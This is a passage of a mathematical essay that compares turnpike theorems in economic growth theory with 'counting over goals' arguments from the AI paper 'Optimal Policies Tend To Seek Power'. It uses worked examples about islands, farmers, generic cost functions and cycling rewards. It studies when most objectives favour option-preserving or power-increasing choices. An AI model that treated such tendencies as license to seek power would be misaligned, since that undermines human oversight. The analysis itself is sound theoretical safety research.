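Restarting the value-loss argument at a later date doesn't help here, because a driver who has gone to the island can't change roads later. It helps in growth theory because a planner who has stayed away from the turnpike can still join it.

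## Can counting over goals tell growth theory anything new?

In the three-good economy, every planner with five or more periods converts A into M first, whatever the target, so counting the planners who make that move adds nothing to Radner's theorem. A count adds something only when planners with the same technology and plenty of time still choose differently. This can happen if a choice is irreversible, if several paths grow equally fast, or if an economy needs a certain size before it can grow.

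### A choice between two islands

Suppose a settler with one unit of savings can sail to either of two islands but can't leave after arriving. On the first, the savings become wool, which grows by 10 per cent a year. On the second, they become wine, which grows by 5 per cent a year. After T years, the settler has either 1.10^T units of wool or 1.05^T units of wine.

A settler who values a unit of wine 100 times as much as a unit of wool should choose wine for plans of up to 98 years and wool for longer plans. If the settler values wine a million times as much, wool is better for plans of 297 years or more. Wine is the better choice for plans of every length only if the settler has no use for wool.

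If the values of the two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that wool is better is

1 − ½ × (1.05/1.10)^T,

which is 69 per cent at 10 years and 95 per cent at 50. More options on the slower island only delay this. With nine goods there instead of one, all growing by 5 per cent, the slower island is better for most draws in plans of up to 12 years, and the faster one from 13 years on.

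If every good grows by 10 per cent a year, with wool on the first island and a choice of wine or olives on the second, the growth factors cancel and the second island is better for two-thirds of draws, as the bridge was at the driver's fork. In long enough plans, the number of goods on each island therefore matters only when the growth rates are equal, but a small difference in growth rates can take a long time to outweigh it. If the two goods on the second island grow by 9.9 per cent instead, that island is still better for most draws in plans of up to 316 years.

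Growth theorists often exclude such cases by assuming that the economy is irreducible, meaning that growth at the greatest rate produces some of every good. (The three-good economy isn't irreducible either, but this causes no problem because M can become A or B.) Without irreducibility, von Neumann's three conditions can hold at more than one growth factor. On the original islands, they hold at 1.10, with wool production and a positive price for wool. They also hold at 1.05, with wine production, a positive price for wine and a price of zero for wool. Each equilibrium gives a turnpike for the settlers on its island, but no turnpike applies to both groups.

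### When the copy isn't exact

The two-thirds result relies on wine and olives being equally good copies of wool. Suppose instead that olives yield 10 per cent less in total than either wool or wine, however long the plan. When values are drawn uniformly, the share of draws that favour the second island falls only from 66.7 to 63.5 per cent.

The permutation argument still works here, but it gives a weaker result. Swapping the values of wool and wine turns every settler who prefers the first island into one who prefers the second, so at least half of the settlers in every orbit still prefer the second. The two-to-one ratio also required swapping wool and olives, which no longer works. For example, if the values are 10, 9.5 and 2, settlers prefer the first island under three of the six possible assignments and the second under the other three.

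If wine also yields 10 per cent less, neither swap works. With values of 10, 9.5 and 9.2, the first island is better under all six assignments, because even a good worth 10 brings only 9 on the second. If the values are instead drawn from a uniform distribution, the second island is still better for 60 per cent of draws, and it remains better for most draws until the shortfall reaches 25 per cent.

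*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* leaves to future work the case where sets of options are "almost similar". Applying its results to growth theory would require that case, since two industries seldom have exactly the same yield. Until that case is worked out, a probability distribution over targets is a better tool than an orbit for economies with unequal yields, provided someone can defend the choice of distribution.

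### Several equally fast paths

Panek's "multilane" turnpikes, bundles of equally fast rays, are exact ties of this kind. In a 2023 article in Economics and Business Review, he lets investment improve the technology over time and proves that an optimal path that reaches the bundle stays on it, except perhaps in the last period.

The theorem doesn't determine which lane the path uses, and one of its assumptions removes most of the planner's reasons to prefer one lane to another. The assumption is that, along the whole bundle, the planner's utility equals a fixed multiple of the stocks' value at equilibrium prices. This excludes a planner who would rather finish with wine than with wool of the same value, which is the kind of preference that a count over targets is about.

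Suppose a ferry connects the two islands with equal growth, and exchanging one's whole stock for a good from the other island takes a year, during which the stock does not grow. Two-thirds of settlers should still start on the second island, because their favourite good is there. But a settler who starts on the wrong island now loses only about 9 per cent of the final stock. Counting over goals predicts where most settlers start, and the turnpike argument limits how much the starting island can affect the final stock.

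Changing technology can also break the tie. In Panek's 2020 model, one ray, the "peak" turnpike, keeps the greatest growth rate from a certain date to the end of the plan, while the others may not. The planner's utility then has to match market value only along the peak ray, although it still can't exceed market value elsewhere.

### Economies with a threshold

The standard one-good growth model assumes that each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. *A Complete Characterization of Optimal Growth Paths in an Aggregated Model* (Dechert and Nishimura 2012, first published in 1983) points out that the well-known result that optimal growth moves steadily towards a single steady state relies on such convex technology. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba 1978) studies an economy in which each extra unit of capital adds more output than the one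 before at first, and less only later.

An economy like this can have a critical capital stock. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2015), in *Critical Capital Stock in a Continuous-Time Growth Model*, define it as a threshold such that every optimal path starting below it converges to a lower steady state and every optimal path starting above it converges to a higher one. They add that the threshold need not be an optimal steady state itself, which makes it hard to characterize.

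The threshold depends on the planner's goal as well as on the technology, so counting over goals can add something here. Suppose a farmer has some sacks of grain and a plot that yields one sack a year. The farmer can trade ten sacks for a mill, but only once, and the mill yields two extra sacks a year starting the next year. The farmer wants to maximize the discounted number of sacks eaten.

With 7 sacks, the farmer can eat them now and one sack a year from then on, or save for three years, buy the mill and eat three sacks a year from the fourth. With a discount factor of γ, saving is better if

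3γ⁴/(1 − γ) > 7 + γ/(1 − γ),

which requires γ to be above about 0.874. The table gives the same threshold for other starting stocks, and the share of farmers who should save if their discount factors are uniform between 0.8 and 0.9.

| Sacks at the start | Discount factor needed | Share who should save |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.886 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.874 | 26% |
| 8 | 0.865 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.833 | 67% |

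A theorem about a single planner gives one critical stock. The count shows how many of a varied group of farmers would choose to leave poverty from each starting point, and how much a gift of two or three sacks would change that number. But the permutation argument doesn't help with this count, because swapping the utilities of different amounts of grain would produce farmers who prefer to eat less, while the farmers in the table differ only in patience.

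### Control theory's own "most"

Turnpike theory already has theorems about most objectives, but they use "most" in another sense. In *Turnpike Properties in the Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* (2006), Zaslavski considers a planner who must travel between two given points over a long time, at a running cost that depends on time, position and velocity. A cost function has the turnpike property if every optimal path stays close to one trajectory except within a bounded time of the start and the end, with the same bound for all endpoints in a given region.

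Zaslavski proves that a generic cost function has this property. "Generic" means that the property holds on the intersection of a sequence of open, dense sets of functions, a notion of size known as Baire category. A set of functions is dense if every function has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open if a small enough change to a member never takes it out of the set.

The proof starts with any cost function and a path that is optimal for it over an infinite horizon, then adds a small extra cost that is zero on this path and positive everywhere else. Leaving the path now always causes a value loss, even if it did not before, so the path becomes a turnpike. Optimal paths for all sufficiently similar cost functions also stay near it most of the time.

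The running cost corresponds to the running reward in an MDP, so Zaslavski's theorem, like the power-seeking theorems, describes what happens as the running reward varies. But it establishes only that a typical objective has a turnpike, not where the turnpike is. In the symmetric network of A, B and M, it corresponds to the fact that every reward function with a single highest reward has a turnpike. Only a count shows that each of the three goods is the turnpike for a third of the permutations.

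A generic property can also be very unlikely. If we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an interval of length 0.005, the second with one of 0.0025, and so on, halving each time, the intervals together form an open, dense set. Their total length is at most 0.01, so a number drawn uniformly has at most a 1 per cent chance of being in one of them. Repeating this with ever smaller intervals, and keeping only the numbers covered every time, gives a generic set of length zero.

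A property that is generic in a large class of objectives may fail for every objective in a smaller class. Cost functions that don't change over time are nowhere dense in Zaslavski's main class, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In one of his examples, the cost is zero only for moving around a circle at a constant speed. A long optimal path stays near the circle most of the time but doesn't settle at any point on it. In his talk *Turnpike properties in the calculus of variations and optimal control*, Zaslavski (2018) states a weaker theorem for generic time-independent costs, in which the turnpike can be a whole set of points.

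The version closest to an MDP, by Zaslavski (2013), covers discrete time, a compact state space and no discounting. Again, a generic objective has the turnpike property. In a finite deterministic MDP, most reward functions, in both senses of "most", give different average rewards to any two simple cycles that visit different sets of states. This is because there are finitely many simple cycles, and each such pair ties only on a set of reward functions that has zero volume and whose complement is open and dense.

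### Which cycles are best for typical rewards?

Researchers in ergodic optimization go further and ask what the best long-run behaviour looks like. In their systems a fixed rule moves the state, and the only choice is where to start. One such rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. From most starting points, the state eventually comes close to every number in the interval, but 1/3 becomes 2/3 and then 1/3 again. If the reward is the distance to the nearest whole number, this cycle earns 1/3 per period, and no starting point has a higher long-run average.

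The proof is a value-loss argument. Let d be the distance in this period and d′ the distance in the next. If d is at least 1/4, then d′ = 1 − 2d, and otherwise d′ = 2d. In both cases

d + (d′ − d)/3 ≤ 1/3.

This is the inequality for a planner with a running reward, where d is both the reward and the stock and 1/3 is the price. Summing it over many periods cancels every stock term except the first and last.

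In *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems*, Hunt and Ott (1996) presented numerical evidence and analysis indicating that a short cycle typically gives the best average of a smooth reward in a chaotic system. Zoldi and Greenside (1997) replied in *Comment on “Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems”* that this isn't true in general. A long cycle can be best if it spends enough of its time in a favourable region.

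Mathematicians have now proved for many systems that some cycle, whatever its length, is typically best. In *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*, Contreras (2013) proved this for expanding maps, such as the doubling rule. He showed that a single cycle is the only optimum for an open, dense set of Lipschitz reward functions (those with limited steepness). His proof uses a "sub-action", a function of the state that plays the same role as the value of the stocks in the inequality above.

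Contreras also cites an opposite result by Bousch. For generic continuous reward functions, which can be arbitrarily steep, the optimum extends over the whole space instead of being a cycle. The typical behaviour therefore depends on which reward functions one allows.

The theorems of Contreras and Bousch are about open and dense sets, but Hunt and Ott's conjecture was about probability. Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, proved a probabilistic version for Lipschitz rewards on a standard class of systems whose states are sequences of symbols. They construct random perturbations that, when added to any such reward function, produce with probability 1 a function with a single best cycle, which remains the best under further small changes to the function.

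*Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems* (Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the open-and-dense result to many more symbolic systems. It also gives the first examples in which the result fails even though cycles can approximate every long-run pattern. In those systems, a pattern that never repeats stays optimal under every small change to certain reward functions.

These results suggest a limit on orbits as a model of goals. Swapping the rewards of distant states can turn a gently varying reward function into a jagged one, so a single orbit can contain both kinds, and Contreras's and Bousch's results depend on the difference between them. If real goals give similar states similar rewards, most of the reward functions counted over all permutations are unlike real goals.

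### Majorities that don't make a ranking

Planners who share a turnpike agree on the long-run ranking of their options. Comparing options two at a time by which one most goals favor may not produce a ranking, and the same is true of pairwise comparisons of POWER.

Suppose three islands have one, two and three goods, all six goods grow equally fast, and their values are independent and uniform. Then 3/5 of settlers prefer the three-good island to the two-good island, and 2/3 prefer the two-good island to the one-good island, but only 1/3 rank the islands three, two, one. It would therefore be wrong to predict that most settlers rank all three islands by number of goods, even though, for each pair, most prefer the island with more goods.

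Majorities can also run in a circle if the population isn't a whole orbit. Consider three settlers and three islands, each with one good.

| | Wool | Wine | Olives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First settler | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second settler | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third settler | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With equal growth, wool ranks above wine in two of the three assignments of values, wine ranks above olives in two, and olives rank above wool in two. The whole orbit also contains the other three assignments, and counting all six makes every pair a tie.

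If the goods grow at different rates, the settlers all rank them the same way when the plan is long enough. For example, if wool grows by 10 per cent a year, wine by 9 and olives by 8, all three settlers rank wool first, wine second and olives third in any plan of 121 years or more.

### Goals about whole histories

The goals so far have depended on states, amounts or final stocks. If an agent instead cares about everything that happens along the way, both kinds of convergence can disappear.

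Suppose the driver at the fork has to press one of two buttons after choosing a road. Across the bridge, one button takes her to A and the other to B, while on the island neither does anything. If her goal depends only on where she ends up, the bridge is better for two-thirds of the permutations, as before. If it depends on the whole history, including which button she presses, each road has two possible histories and is better for half of the permutations.

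Goals about histories can also strengthen the tendency. Suppose the driver can choose between A and B in each of ten hours across the bridge, and her goal depends on the sequence of districts but not on the buttons. There are 1,024 possible sequences across the bridge and one on the island, so the bridge is better for 99.9 per cent of the permutations. The count depends heavily on which details of a history the goal can depend on.

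Turnpike theorems fail for unrestricted goals of this kind, because any feasible sequence of moves is the best one for some goal. Suppose a planner can hold A, B or M in each of 50 periods, and every sequence is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best sequence spends at least 40 periods in M is then less than one in ten billion.

Economists have considered a milder kind of dependence on the past, in which earlier consumption changes later tastes. Samuelson's 1971 article *Turnpike Theorems Even Though Tastes Are Intertemporally Dependent* studies this subject. Adding the relevant part of the past to the state shows how a turnpike can survive. For example, someone might get a reward of 10 from a meal of bread or fish, but only 6 if it is the same as the day before. Once the state includes yesterday's meal, this is an ordinary MDP, and its turnpike is to alternate between bread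 and fish. Someone who also wants fish on the last day needs to repeat at most one meal.

This works because the memory is short. If a goal depends on the entire past, the state has to include the entire past, and then no state occurs twice.
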